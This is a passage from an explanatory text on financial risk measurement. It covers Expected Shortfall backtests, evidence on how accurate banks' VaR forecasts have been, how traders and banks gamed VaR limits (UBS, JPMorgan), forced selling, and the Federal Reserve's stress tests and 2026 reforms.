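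Some people took this to mean that nobody could backtest ES. In 2016, however, Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel showed that VaR and ES are elicitable as a pair. If e is the ES forecast and is positive, one suitable penalty is

[ v + max(L − v, 0) / (1 − α) ] / e + ln(e)

The expression in square brackets is the same cost formula, so its lowest average is the true ES. When that average is divided by e and ln(e) is added, the total is lowest when e equals the true ES. For the insurance seller, with v at 0, the average penalty is 5.38 for the correct ES forecast of 80, 5.69 for a forecast of 40 and 5.58 for a forecast of 160.

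Scoring rules are most useful for choosing between models. A model can score better than its rival and still be far too optimistic, so a supervisor also needs a test of whether a bank's forecasts are good enough.

### Backtests for Expected Shortfall

Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely argued in 2014 that elicitability matters for comparing models but not for testing one, and proposed three backtests for ES. The best known divides the loss on each exception day by that day's ES forecast and adds up the results. With the sign arranged so that a positive value means the forecasts were too low, the formula is

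Z = [ sum of L / ES over all exception days ] / [ n × (1 − α) ] − 1

The average value of Z is zero if the forecasts are right. Suppose a bank forecasts a 97.5% ES of 10 every day for 250 days. It should expect 6.25 exceptions with an average loss of 10. If it has eight with an average loss of 14, Z is 0.79. Eight exceptions alone would not look unusual. But Acerbi and Székely found that, for a wide range of distributions, Z exceeds about 0.7 in only 5% of years when the model is correct. The bank's forecasts therefore fail the test because its losses on those eight days were too large.

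One of the other two tests uses only the size of the losses on exception days, and the other uses the whole forecast distribution. To calculate exact probabilities for these tests, an analyst has to simulate losses from the bank's model, so the bank must keep its full forecast distribution for every day, not just two numbers.

In 2022 Qiuqi Wang, Ruodu Wang and Johanna Ziegel proposed a test that works like a series of bets against the bank. It uses e-values, quantities that are never negative and average at most 1 if the forecasts are right. The tester starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and each day stakes part of it on a ticket. For every unit staked, the ticket pays

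max(L − VaR, 0) / [ (1 − α) × (ES − VaR) ]

If both forecasts are right, the average payout is 1, so the tester cannot expect to make money. If the ES forecast is too low, the average payout is above 1, even if the VaR forecast is also wrong. Suppose the 97.5% VaR is 10, the ES is 12, and the tester stakes 2% of their money each day. A day without an exception reduces the tester's money by 2%, while a portfolio loss of 14 multiplies it by 2.58.

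If the forecasts are right, the chance that the tester's money ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the test continues. A supervisor can therefore check the total every day and act as soon as it reaches 20. Someone who ran Kupiec's test every day until the model failed would eventually reject almost any model. But the betting test usually needs stronger evidence to reject a model than a test with a fixed end date does.

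Basel nevertheless checks banks' models by counting VaR exceptions, even though ES now determines the capital requirement. It uses the 99% VaR for the bank as a whole and both the 97.5% and 99% VaR for individual trading desks. A desk loses the right to use its own model if it has more than 30 exceptions at 97.5% or more than 12 at 99%. Both limits are almost five times the expected number.

According to Carver, in *Back-testing expected shortfall*, regulators considered continued testing of VaR sufficient when the committee proposed the switch to ES. Such testing does not check the tail beyond VaR, which was the main reason for the switch. Still, an exception count is easy to understand and requires little more than the assumption that days are independent. The two desk-level tests also check two of the quantiles that go into the 97.5% ES.

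But neither test checks anything beyond the 99% level. If the insurance seller's model puts the cost of a disaster at 100 when it is really 1,000,000, the number of exceptions will still match the model's prediction, so the firm can pass a VaR backtest indefinitely. An ES backtest would reveal the mistake, but only when the first claim occurs.

### How banks' forecasts have performed

*How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2002) was the first study to examine the daily forecasts that large banks actually used. It covered six large American banks, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. Across 3,640 bank-days, a 99% VaR should have produced about 36 exceptions, but there were only 16. Fourteen of those came between August and October 1998, after Russia's default.

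The exceptions were also large. One bank lost roughly 16 times its VaR in one day during that period. Another had only three exceptions in 585 days and passed the coverage test, but failed Christoffersen's test because two of them fell on consecutive days.

Berkowitz and O'Brien compared the banks' models with a simple GARCH model, in which volatility depends on its own recent level and on the size of the latest surprise. The GARCH model used only each bank's past profits and losses, not its current positions. Its VaR was lower on average, and its 43 exceptions were much closer to the expected number than those of the banks' models. At four of the five banks that had exceptions in the 1998 crisis, the GARCH VaR rose by 80% to 250% from its level in the previous three months, while the banks' own figures changed by between −20% and +30%. The GARCH model's exceptions still clustered, with 20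 of the 43 falling in the crisis.

In 2008 Christophe Pérignon, Zi Yin Deng and Zhi Jun Wang published a similar study of the six largest Canadian banks from 1999 to 2005, using data they extracted from graphs in annual reports. They found two exceptions in 7,354 trading days, when 74 were expected.

The 2008 financial crisis was a much harder test. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) examined five large American banks from the early 2000s through the crisis. Before June 2007, the banks had almost no exceptions, and their average VaR was about twice what it needed to be. After that, three of the banks had exceptions on 2.7% to 4% of days, and the other two on 5% and 10%. A rate of 10% is 25 exceptions a year, well above the ten at which the red zone starts.

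| Banks and period | Share of days with an exception (1% expected) |
|---|---|
| Six US banks, 1998–2000, outside August–October 1998 | 0.06% |
| The same banks, August–October 1998 | 3.6% |
| Six Canadian banks, 1999–2005 | 0.03% |
| Five US banks, early 2000s to May 2007 | close to 0% |
| The same banks, from June 2007 | 2.7% to 10% |

Over the whole period, four of the five banks in the later American study had exception rates that did not differ significantly from 1%. They had too few exceptions before the crisis and too many during it, and the two errors roughly cancelled out. A supervisor who looked only at the total would therefore have approved four models that were wrong in both periods. O'Brien and Szerszeń extended the data beyond the crisis in the published version, *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (2017), and found that the banks' VaR was again too high.

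The evidence therefore suggests that forecasts are too high in calm periods and far too low when a crisis begins, at least for large North American banks. The Canadian study is evidence only for the calm periods, because its data end before the 2008 crisis.

Slow updating explains much of the second half. The five banks in O'Brien and Szerszen's study used one to five years of market data, which were about a month out of date on average. Regulators required at least a year of data, which limits how quickly a model can respond. A GARCH model reacted faster in 2007 and 2008 too. It still had too many exceptions, but they showed little clustering. O'Brien and Szerszen's ES estimates from a related model were reasonably close to the average loss on exception days before the crisis but too low during it.

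The high forecasts in calm periods have several causes. The banks' profits included fees, which offset some trading losses and reduced the number of exceptions. Some banks also added up the VaRs of different businesses as if all of them would have their worst day together. *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"* (Manganelli, 2001), a discussion of the 1998–2000 study, adds that supervisors penalise a bank for too many exceptions but not for too few. A bank that wants to avoid a higher multiplier therefore has a reason to report a slightly high VaR, even though it must then hold more capital.

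More recent exceptions have also come in bursts. Bank of America had seven in the first quarter of 2020, more than ten times the number expected in a quarter, and then none until the third quarter of a later year, according to *Bank of America, BNY Mellon incur VAR breaches*.

Goldman Sachs, JP Morgan, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were among the large American banks that had VaR exceptions in the first quarter of 2026, and Goldman Sachs was hit hardest (Walker, 2026, *Wall Street giants rack up VAR breaches*). By August, VaR for share trading at the top American banks had reached its highest level since 2020 (Buttle, 2026, *Equity VAR at top US banks hits highest level since 2020*). Even so, American banks' exceptions more than doubled in a volatile third quarter, and Bank of America and Goldman Sachs received higher VaR capital multipliers (Buttle, November 2026, *Bank of America,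 Goldman hit with higher VAR capital multipliers*).

On the Basel scale, a bank's multiplier rises only if it has at least five exceptions within a year. A correct model would have that many about one year in nine, so a higher multiplier alone is weak evidence against either bank's model. The evidence is not much stronger for having come from two banks, because both were trading in the same turbulent markets.

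## How relying on a risk measure changes the risk

Relying on a VaR forecast can change the losses it is meant to predict. Once a bank uses VaR to set limits or capital, its traders have a reason to prefer positions with a low VaR, including those whose VaR is low only because their losses are too rare to count. If many banks follow the same rule, a fall in prices can force them to sell at the same time.

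### Selling options against a crash

Suppose a trader holds shares and sells put options, which pay their buyers if the share price falls below an agreed level. The trader sets that level so low that the price has only a 0.5% chance of reaching it in any month. The buyers pay 1 a month for options that would cost the trader 150 in a crash.

| Market | Probability | Loss on the shares alone | Loss with the options |
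|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 98% | −1 | −2 |
| Bad month | 1.5% | 20 | 19 |
| Crash | 0.5% | 50 | 199 |

The 99% VaR falls from 20 to 19, and the trader's profit in an ordinary month doubles. Average profit rises from 0.43 to 0.68 a month, because the options bring in 1 and cost 0.75 on average. But the worst loss almost quadruples. If the trader sold twenty times as many options, VaR would fall to 0 and a crash would cost 3,030. A trader with an annual bonus has a 94% chance of avoiding a crash in any one year, and a 74% chance of avoiding one for five years.

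Danielsson describes a variant with two options. The trader buys a put that pays out on losses around the current VaR, and covers part of its cost by selling a put that pays out only on larger losses. This lowers expected profit, so it makes sense only if the aim is to lower VaR itself. Danielsson thinks such trades can be very hard to identify in practice. A trader can also have a computer search for shares with the same expected return and a lower VaR. Some of the shares it finds will be safer, but others will only look safer because they had a few lucky years.

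Danielsson considers ES harder to manipulate. Selling the options raises the trader's 99% ES from 35 to 109, so an ES limit would discourage the trade. However, *Revised Basel III better reflects bank risk, research finds* reports on a study finding that the newer, ES-based capital rules reflect banks' true risks more closely but are still easy to game. In the trader's case, the limit fails if the bank's model puts the probability of the crash below about one in 15,000, as historical simulation does when the record contains no crash. Selling the options then lowers ES as well.

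### Insuring against everything except disaster

A VaR limit can have a similar effect on an investor who has no wish to evade it. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, modelled an investor who wants the best balance of risk and return over a fixed period. The investor must have at most a 1% chance of ending below some floor, such as 90% of starting wealth. Markets in the model are complete, meaning the investor can buy protection against any outcome.

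Protection against the worst outcomes costs the most because it pays out when money is scarcest. A VaR limit restricts how often an investor's wealth falls below a floor, but not how far it falls. The best way to comply is therefore to guarantee exactly the floor in moderately bad markets and buy no protection for the worst 1% of outcomes. Paying for the guarantee leaves less wealth in every other outcome, including the worst ones, so the investor loses more in a disaster than someone with no limit would.

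Basak and Shapiro compared this with a limit on the average shortfall below the floor, valued at market prices. Like ES, this limit depends on the size of losses, but it uses a fixed floor instead of the worst 1% of outcomes and is not based on a coherent measure. An investor under this limit buys partial protection against the worst outcomes and loses less in them than an investor with no limit.

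In the paper's numerical examples, a VaR limit made losses in the worst outcomes 1% to 10% larger than they were with no limit, a fairly modest increase. These losses were often two to ten times as large as under the alternative limit, but that ratio depends heavily on how strict the alternative is. In one example with a one-year horizon, the ratio is 9.9 when the average shortfall may not exceed 0.5% of starting wealth, and 2.6 when it may reach 2%.

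The problem may be smaller still in real markets, where prices can jump. The original model assumes that prices move smoothly. In *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) allowed for sudden jumps and found that the investor then moves towards insuring against all outcomes, which eases the problem. They also found that an investor who underestimates the jumps will breach the VaR limit.

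### UBS and the positions that used no VaR

The Swiss bank UBS wrote down about $42.8 billion between the start of 2007 and the middle of 2008, largely on American mortgages. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), $21.7 billion of this came from "super senior" slices of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools mortgage-backed securities and divides the claims on them into slices. The lower slices absorb losses first, so the super senior slice at the top had the highest credit rating and a very low yield.

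UBS held $50 billion of these top slices. It had bought $20.8 billion of them from other firms, according to its 2008 report to shareholders, which Salmon quotes in *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*. For the largest group, UBS usually bought protection against only the first losses, up to 2% to 4% of the position, because an analysis of past prices indicated that this would cover any loss. The trading desk then considered the position fully hedged, although UBS would bear any losses beyond that limit.

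UBS's risk reports left out fully hedged positions, and its risk managers regarded the super-senior holdings as "VaR neutral", so the reports didn't show them. The holdings also needed very little capital. The desk could borrow cheaply from the rest of the bank to finance them and record a small profit at once. Because the yield was so low, the desk needed a very large position to make much money, and most of UBS's business lines had no limit on face value. UBS eventually wrote down about 43% of the $50 billion.

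UBS wanted its investment bank to grow quickly but had little appetite for risk, and it repeatedly rejected requests for higher limits. The easiest way to grow was therefore to add positions that used none of the VaR limit. This could happen without anyone hiding anything, and the Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that risk controllers had knowingly ignored the danger or that managers had consciously taken incalculable risks to earn a bonus.

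Roughly half of UBS's write-downs thus came from positions that VaR barely registered. ES would probably have missed them too, because the main error was in the inputs. UBS relied on credit ratings, and its VaR and stress tests drew on five years of "relatively positive growth", according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*. VaR gave managers no warning, but they missed other chances to limit the risk. The bank discarded harsher assumptions as unrealistic. In March 2007 a risk committee rejected hard limits on the size of the balance sheet, which would not have required any estimate of probability. A year later UBS removed its American mortgage exposures from its VaR calculation because it no longer considered VaR adequate for such illiquid positions (*5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue* quotes its explanation).

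### JPMorgan's new model

VaR did give a warning at JPMorgan Chase, the successor to the bank that released RiskMetrics. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested surplus deposits, had built a large portfolio of credit derivatives, whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. In January 2012 the office's VaR exceeded its limit of $95 million, when the target for the entire bank was only $125 million. Danielsson recounts that the person in charge of the VaR e-mailed colleagues with the subject line "Optimising regulatory capital".

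At the end of that month the office adopted a new VaR model. The bank reported a first-quarter VaR of $67 million for the office, then went back to the old model in May and restated the figure as $129 million, according to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*. Part of the difference came from a spreadsheet formula error, which the bank found in its own inquiry (Treasury & Risk, 2013, *Spreadsheet Snags*). The formula divided a change in rates by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which halved the result and lowered the VaR.

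Once the limit no longer constrained it, the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in net face value in the first quarter, according to a US Senate investigation. JPMorgan eventually lost more than $6.2 billion, and by April 2013 it was using at least its fourth model for the portfolio in 15 months, as Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013) records.

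The old model would not have predicted that loss either. Its estimate of $129 million was about a fiftieth of the loss, though the comparison is a little unfair because the VaR covered one day and the losses built up over months. The limit could still have been useful, because under the old model the office would have had to shrink the portfolio or openly ask for permission to exceed it.

Managers disregarded other warnings too. A risk manager dismissed one model's estimate of a possible $6.3 billion loss as "garbage", according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the investigation. When the portfolio reached about 270% of another limit, the head of the office agreed to raise the limit. The magazine CFO reports that the office's risk committee met infrequently and that its new chief risk officer was still learning the job. Most of the blame for this loss therefore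 belongs to people who replaced or overrode the measures they had. VaR made this easier than a cap on face value would have, because changing a model looks like a technical improvement. A mistake that lowers VaR is also likely to last longer than one that raises it, because traders close to a limit will complain only when VaR is too high.

### When everyone has to sell

UBS and JPMorgan were each misled about their own positions. In 2002, Jon Danielsson and the economist Hyun Song Shin described a different danger, which arises when many firms react to the same signal. They called it endogenous risk because it comes from within the market rather than from an outside event such as an earthquake. They compared it to London's Millennium Bridge, which closed two days after it opened in June 2000. When the bridge swayed slightly, people all adjusted their steps at the same moment and in the same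 direction to keep their balance, which made it sway more.

With VaR limits, the process runs as follows:

1. Prices fall and firms lose money.
2. The recent losses raise estimates of volatility, so VaR rises even for firms that have not changed their positions.
3. Firms close to their limits have to sell, because new capital is hard to raise quickly in a falling market.
4. Many of them hold similar assets, so their sales push prices down further.
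5. The new losses raise VaR again, and more firms reach their limits.

Historical data give little warning of this if they come from a time when fewer firms followed such rules.

Tobias Adrian and Shin worked out how the rule affects a bank's borrowing. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 5, just enough to cover a VaR of 5% of its assets. If prices fall by 1%, its assets are worth 99 and its capital is 4. That is enough capital for assets of 80, so the bank has to sell 19. If the turbulence also raises VaR to 8% of assets, the bank can hold only 50 and has to sell 49, about half of what it owns, even before its sales affect the price.

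When markets are calm, VaR falls, so banks with VaR limits can borrow more to buy assets, and their purchases push prices up. Adrian and Shin found that the leverage of large American investment banks rose as their assets grew and fell as they shrank, while the leverage of households did the opposite. VaR limits would produce the pattern seen at the banks, but they may not have caused it, because lenders also demand more collateral in turbulent times.

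The best-known case is Long-Term Capital Management. The hedge fund bought bonds and bet against similar but more expensive ones, expecting the price gaps to close. It began 1998 with about $4.8 billion of capital and had borrowed enough to hold more than 25 times as much in assets. When Russia defaulted in August, investors rushed into the safest and most easily traded bonds, and the gaps widened. Banks with similar trades sold to cut their losses, which widened the gaps further. By the end of August the fund had $2.3 billion of capital left and still held about $125 billion of assets, over 50 times its capital. It could not sell on that scale without adding to its own losses. In September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together 14 banks and securities firms, which put in about $3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly collapse.

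It is hard to say how much VaR limits contributed. Basak and Shapiro suggest that the widespread use of VaR could help explain the large losses of that August. In their model, an investor under a VaR limit who is close to breaching the floor buys more shares than an investor with no limit, in the hope of a recovery. That is nearly the opposite of the forced selling in Danielsson and Shin's account, so the two effects cannot just be added together. The banks in Berkowitz and O'Brien's study provide little evidence either way, because their VaR figures changed fairly little in the crisis. Their models may have reacted too slowly to force any sales, or the banks may have sold just enough to stay within their limits. The fund's leverage is a simpler explanation for most of its own loss. At 25 to 1, a 4% fall in the value of its assets would have wiped out its capital, whatever its VaR was.

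### Why banks keep the limits

Defenders of VaR limits can argue that the limits still curb ordinary kinds of excessive risk-taking, and the same evidence partly supports them. The investor in Basak and Shapiro's model is fully protected in moderately bad markets. UBS's limits restrained the businesses whose risks VaR could measure, and JPMorgan's growing portfolio breached its VaR limit in January 2012, before most of the losses occurred.

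The effect on markets as a whole is less clear. Basak and Shapiro found that investors with VaR limits make prices more volatile in falling markets and less volatile in rising ones. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg extended the model in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices* and found that these investors tend to reduce volatility, as regulators intend, but in some cases make extreme losses more likely.

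Forced selling also complicates the case for models that react faster. When Berkowitz and O'Brien's GARCH VaR rose by between 80% and 250% in the 1998 crisis, a bank already at a fixed VaR limit would have had to cut its positions by 44% to 71% to stay within it. One bank might manage that, but if all of them tried at once, there might be few buyers. Banks that normally stay well below their limits would have to sell less, although they would also earn less in good years.

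## Stress tests: losses under a chosen scenario

A stress test calculates what a bank or portfolio would lose if a specified event happened, without requiring an estimate of how likely the event is. If the insurance seller tests the scenario in which the disaster happens, the loss is 100 whether the probability is 0.8% or one in a million. Stress tests therefore suit events with no track record, such as the break-up of a currency union or a catastrophe caused by an AI system.

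Stress tests are also harder to pass with positions that only look safe. Selling crash options lowered the trader's 99% VaR, but a stress test would show the loss in a crash rising from 50 to 199. Making the crash less likely would not reduce that figure. The trader could still get around a limit based on the test by selling insurance against an event the test does not cover.

The lack of a probability is a weakness too. A board that learns it could lose 199 still has to decide whether to hold 199 in capital, get rid of the options or accept the risk. To decide, it usually makes a rough guess at the probability.

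### Historical, hypothetical and reverse tests

In a historical test, the bank applies the price changes of a past crisis to its current positions. It might calculate its loss if share prices fell by a fifth in one day, as they did in the United States on 19 October 1987. The arithmetic is the same as in historical simulation, but the analyst chooses a bad episode instead of relying on one to appear in the last 500 days. Regulators do something similar when they calibrate ES to a crisis period. Managers can't easily dismiss such a scenario as impossible, because it has already happened. But newer products, such as UBS's super senior slices, may have no prices from past crises.

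A hypothetical test uses an invented event, such as the collapse of a currency peg that has held for decades. It can include new products and new dangers, but only those that someone thinks of. Managers can also reject anything that seems far-fetched. UBS, for example, discarded harsher assumptions as unrealistic.

A reverse stress test starts from a bank's failure and works back to what could cause it. A bank with assets of 100 and capital of 8 is insolvent if its assets lose more than 8, so its managers list the events that could do that and consider how plausible each one is. Britain's Financial Services Authority began requiring such tests after the 2008 crisis. A reverse test of UBS's super senior holdings would have started from a loss too large for the bank's protection to cover. Working back from that loss would probably have led UBS's managers to consider a nationwide fall in house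 prices, though they might still have thought it implausible.

A reverse test starts from the loss, so nobody can make that loss comfortably small. But a large bank can fail in many ways, and its managers may still overlook the one that matters.

### Searching for the worst plausible scenario

Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, replaced the hand-picked scenario with a search. The analyst sets a limit on how implausible a scenario may be, and a computer finds the largest loss within that limit. They measured implausibility by the Mahalanobis distance:

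d = √[ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ]

Here x is the list of market changes in the scenario, μ is the list of their averages, and Σ is the table of their variances and covariances. For a single price, d is the number of standard deviations from the average. With several prices, d also depends on their correlations. If two markets usually rise and fall together, a scenario in which both fall has a smaller distance than one in which they move by the same amounts in opposite directions.

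The bank in the parametric VaR example has two trading positions with standard deviations of $3 million and $4 million and a correlation of 0.5. Suppose the analyst allows a distance of up to 3.

| Scenario | First loss ($m) | Second loss ($m) | Total ($m) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First loses 3 standard deviations, second unchanged | 9 | 0 | 9 | 3.46 |
| First loses 3 standard deviations, second moves as expected | 9 | 6 | 15 | 3 |
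| Both lose 3 standard deviations | 9 | 12 | 21 | 3.46 |
| Worst scenario within the limit | 7.40 | 10.85 | 18.25 | 3 |

Analysts often change one price and leave the others alone, as in the first row. That scenario is milder and less plausible than the second, in which the other position loses the amount expected from the correlation. Breuer and colleagues proved that, in general, once an analyst has chosen values for some prices, setting the rest to their expected values given those choices produces the most plausible complete scenario. The search then finds a loss $3.25 million larger at the same distance.

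In this example, the worst loss is three times the portfolio's standard deviation, so a parametric VaR would have given the same information about its size. The search also identifies the scenario, which shows managers that most of the loss comes from the second position. For portfolios with options, the search can find losses that a conventional test would miss, because some of these portfolios lose more in a moderate fall than in a crash.

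However, the analyst has to estimate Σ from past data. After a calm period the standard deviations are small, so a limit of 3 rules out price moves that would be common in a turbulent market. A scenario in which two closely related markets move apart also looks implausible, although Long-Term Capital Management lost most of its capital in such a scenario. In *Systematic Stress Tests with Entropic Plausibility Constraints* (2013), Breuer and Imre Csiszár extended the method to search over alternative probability distributions instead of single scenarios, much like the adversary who changes the probabilities in the definition of ES.

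### The Federal Reserve's 2026 test

Supervisors mostly use hypothetical scenarios. For its annual test, the Federal Reserve feeds a recession scenario and data from each bank into its own models. The 2026 scenario was a severe global recession, and the test covered 32 banks over the nine quarters to the first quarter of 2028.

| | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | up 5.9 points to 10% | up 5.5 points to 10% |
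| Economic output | down 7.8% | down 4.6% |
| House prices | down 33% | down 30% |
| Commercial property prices | down 30% | down 39% |
| Share prices | down 50% | down 58% |
| Ten-year government bond yield | down 3.3 points to 1.0% | down 1.8 points to 2.3% |

Part of the scenario follows a rule. Fed governor Michael Barr explains in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) that unemployment must normally peak at 10% or more, so it rises more when the economy starts out stronger. The rule is meant to offset the tendency of borrowers to look safer in good times than they really are.

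The models then project how much the banks would lose on each kind of loan. The figures below come from the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario*.

| Type of loan | Share lost | Loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | 17.1% | 203.0 |
| Loans to businesses | 9.0% | 158.2 |
| Commercial property | 8.8% | 76.5 |
| Other consumer loans, such as car loans | 7.3% | 54.1 |
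| First mortgages | 1.5% | 22.5 |
| Second mortgages and home equity loans | 3.2% | 5.5 |
| Other loans | 3.8% | 105.0 |
| All loans | 6.9% | 624.9 |

Trading losses and the failure of trading partners add $37 billion, securities add $7 billion, and other items, such as loans that banks carry at market value, add $39 billion. The total is $708 billion.

The banks would also earn $719 billion over the nine quarters, after expenses but before these losses. They would roughly break even, with a pre-tax profit of $1.2 billion. Their capital would still fall at first because the losses would exceed the income. The test measures capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. This ratio would drop from 12.8% to 11.2% after a year, a decline worth about $200 billion, and recover to 12.7% by the end. The regulatory minimum is 4.5%.

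Results for individual banks depend as much on income as on losses. Synchrony, which specialises in credit cards, would lose 20.7% of its loans, the highest rate in the test, but its capital ratio would barely change because its cards also earn a lot of income. First Citizens would lose only 8.6% of its loans, but its ratio would fall from 11.2% to 6.7%, the lowest of the 32 banks.

The Federal Reserve (2026) announced that large banks were "well positioned to weather a severe recession". This conclusion depends heavily on the income projection. If the banks earned 25% less than projected, they would be about $180 billion worse off over the test's nine quarters, nearly as much as the whole projected fall in capital. The test also leaves out contagion, the further losses that banks would cause one another if several were in trouble at once.

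### How the result sets a bank's capital

Since 2020 the Fed has used the test to set each bank's stress capital buffer, which the bank must hold on top of the 4.5% minimum. The buffer is the projected fall in the capital ratio plus a year of planned dividends, or 2.5% if that is higher. Goldman Sachs's ratio fell by 2.9 points in the 2026 test. If it planned dividends worth 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets, its buffer under this formula would be 3.4%. Wells Fargo's ratio fell by 1.4 points, so with the same dividends the sum would be 1.9% and the 2.5% floor would apply. A bank that dips into its buffer does not fail, but it faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

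This gives the stress test the same role that VaR and ES have in the rules for trading losses. The Fed has decided that banks should survive a recession with 10% unemployment, but it has not estimated how likely such a recession is.

The 2026 results did not change any bank's buffer, however, because the Fed's board had voted in February 2026 to keep the existing buffers until 2027 while it revised its models. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, said that waiting for public comments would let the Fed correct deficiencies in those models, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, objecting to freezing the buffers at "outdated levels" when the new test reflected the banks' latest risks. Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital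 changes at stake*, reported that the fall in the aggregate ratio was the smallest since the 2020 redesign. The freeze may therefore have kept some banks' buffers higher than the new results would have.

### Institutions that passed and then failed

A supervisory stress test failed badly at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that guarantee a large share of American mortgages. From 2002, their regulator used one to set part of their capital requirement. Both companies met that requirement until shortly before the government took control of them in September 2008. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) identifies two main causes. The regulator never updated the model's parameters while the rule was in force, even though mortgage lending was changing, and its scenario assumed too small a fall in house prices. Each error made the projected losses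 much too low.

European supervisors also passed banks that soon ran into trouble. In July 2010 they tested 91 banks, and only seven failed. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed, but that November Ireland had to ask for an international rescue, largely because of its banks. In the 2011 test, the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia had a capital ratio of 10.4% in the adverse scenario, more than twice the 5% pass mark. Three months later it needed a government rescue. Dexia held a lot of government bonds from the weaker eurozone countries and relied on short-term borrowing. The scenario did not include a default by a eurozone government, and the pass mark applied only to capital, so it did not measure whether other banks would keep lending to Dexia.

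Silicon Valley Bank had invested much of its customers' deposits in long-term bonds. These lost value as American interest rates rose by more than four percentage points in a year, and in March 2023 the bank collapsed after a run by its depositors. The Fed's severe scenarios for 2022 and 2023 did not include a sharp rise in interest rates. Silicon Valley Bank was not due to take the Fed's test until 2024, but a scenario with such a rise might have drawn attention to the danger at other banks.

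Interest rates fall in the 2025 and 2026 scenarios too. Rates usually fall in a recession, but this raises the value of banks' bonds, which makes the test easier for a bank with Silicon Valley Bank's weakness. The Fed has run extra scenarios, including one that combined a recession with high inflation, but it did not use them to set capital requirements.

Each of these cases has its own explanation, but Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012), in *Stress-testing macro stress testing*, give a more general one. Shortly before a crisis, asset prices are high, few borrowers default and bank profits are good, so the financial system looks strongest when it is most fragile. Models that rely on recent data then project small losses, so a test in good times tends to reassure people when it should alarm them. The paper concludes that such tests are poor early warnings but can be useful for managing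 a crisis that has already begun.

The American test of 2009 supports the second half of that conclusion. Investors did not know which banks could survive when the government examined 19 of them and published the results. It required ten to raise a total of $75 billion, and nine of those raised what they needed from private investors within six months. Barr, then at the Treasury, recalls that bank shares recovered after the results came out, but he gives much of the credit to the government's promise of public money for any bank that could not raise enough.

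The capital ratio fell so little in the 2026 test partly because banks' net interest income improved during 2025. The Fed's models project higher income in a recession when recent income has been higher. Rapid loan growth had the opposite effect because it raised projected losses. The small fall still partly reflects a good year, so it is weaker evidence of the banks' strength than it appears.

### The dispute over the 2026 reforms

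On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised changes to make its stress test more transparent and the results less volatile, with only Barr voting against. The Fed will invite public comment every year on its scenarios and on any major changes to its models. From 2028 it will average the results of the last two tests to set each bank's buffer. Banks with large trading books will face two market shocks a year, and the worse of the two will count. According to a Chinese news report by 鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, the Fed expects the changes to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level.

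If each year's result were independent of the others, averaging two years would by itself cut the typical year-to-year change by about half, because the average moves by half the difference between the newest result and the one it replaces. But averaging also makes the buffer slower to respond. If a bank's projected loss rises from 3% to 5% and stays there, its buffer will reflect only half of the increase in the first year.

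The reforms followed a December 2024 lawsuit in which banks' trade associations complained that the Fed set capital requirements using models and scenarios that outsiders could not comment on. Bowman largely agreed. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) quotes her criticising the programme for limited transparency, unreasonable swings from year to year and the lack of a meaningful appeals process. Two other governors, Christopher Waller and Stephen Miran, expected openness to improve accountability and trust, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*. Miran also thought the assumptions proposed for the 2026 scenario looked implausible.

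Barr's main objection is that banks will exploit what they learn. In the late 2010s some of them bought short-term hedges that would pay out only in a deep recession like the one in the Fed's scenario. The hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession extremely unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. They would have been little use in a real recession, because renewing them would have become far too expensive as the economy got worse. Banks could do more of this if they knew the models in detail. They could also buy assets whose losses the models underestimate, and if many banks bought the same ones, they would all be exposed to the same mistake.

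When the Fed proposed the changes, Barr made further objections in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025). He argued that annual comments could gradually push capital down, because banks will complain only about models that overstate their losses. He also calculated that the new models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised the projected capital ratios in the 2024 and 2025 tests by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. The Fed expected a new model of banks' income to offset most of this, but Barr doubted that the offset would last, because that model would rely on the industry's own estimates.

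Supporters reply that supervisors can deal with gaming separately. An official quoted by GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, said supervisors would monitor changes in banks' portfolios through regular examinations. The recession hedges are evidence for both sides. Supervisors eventually stopped them, but banks had devised them without seeing the full models, so secrecy was not much protection.

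Barr also cites Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as a warning against letting a test become formulaic. The comparison fits the models well, since a lengthy public process makes them harder to update, but it is less apt for the scenario, which the Fed will still revise every year.

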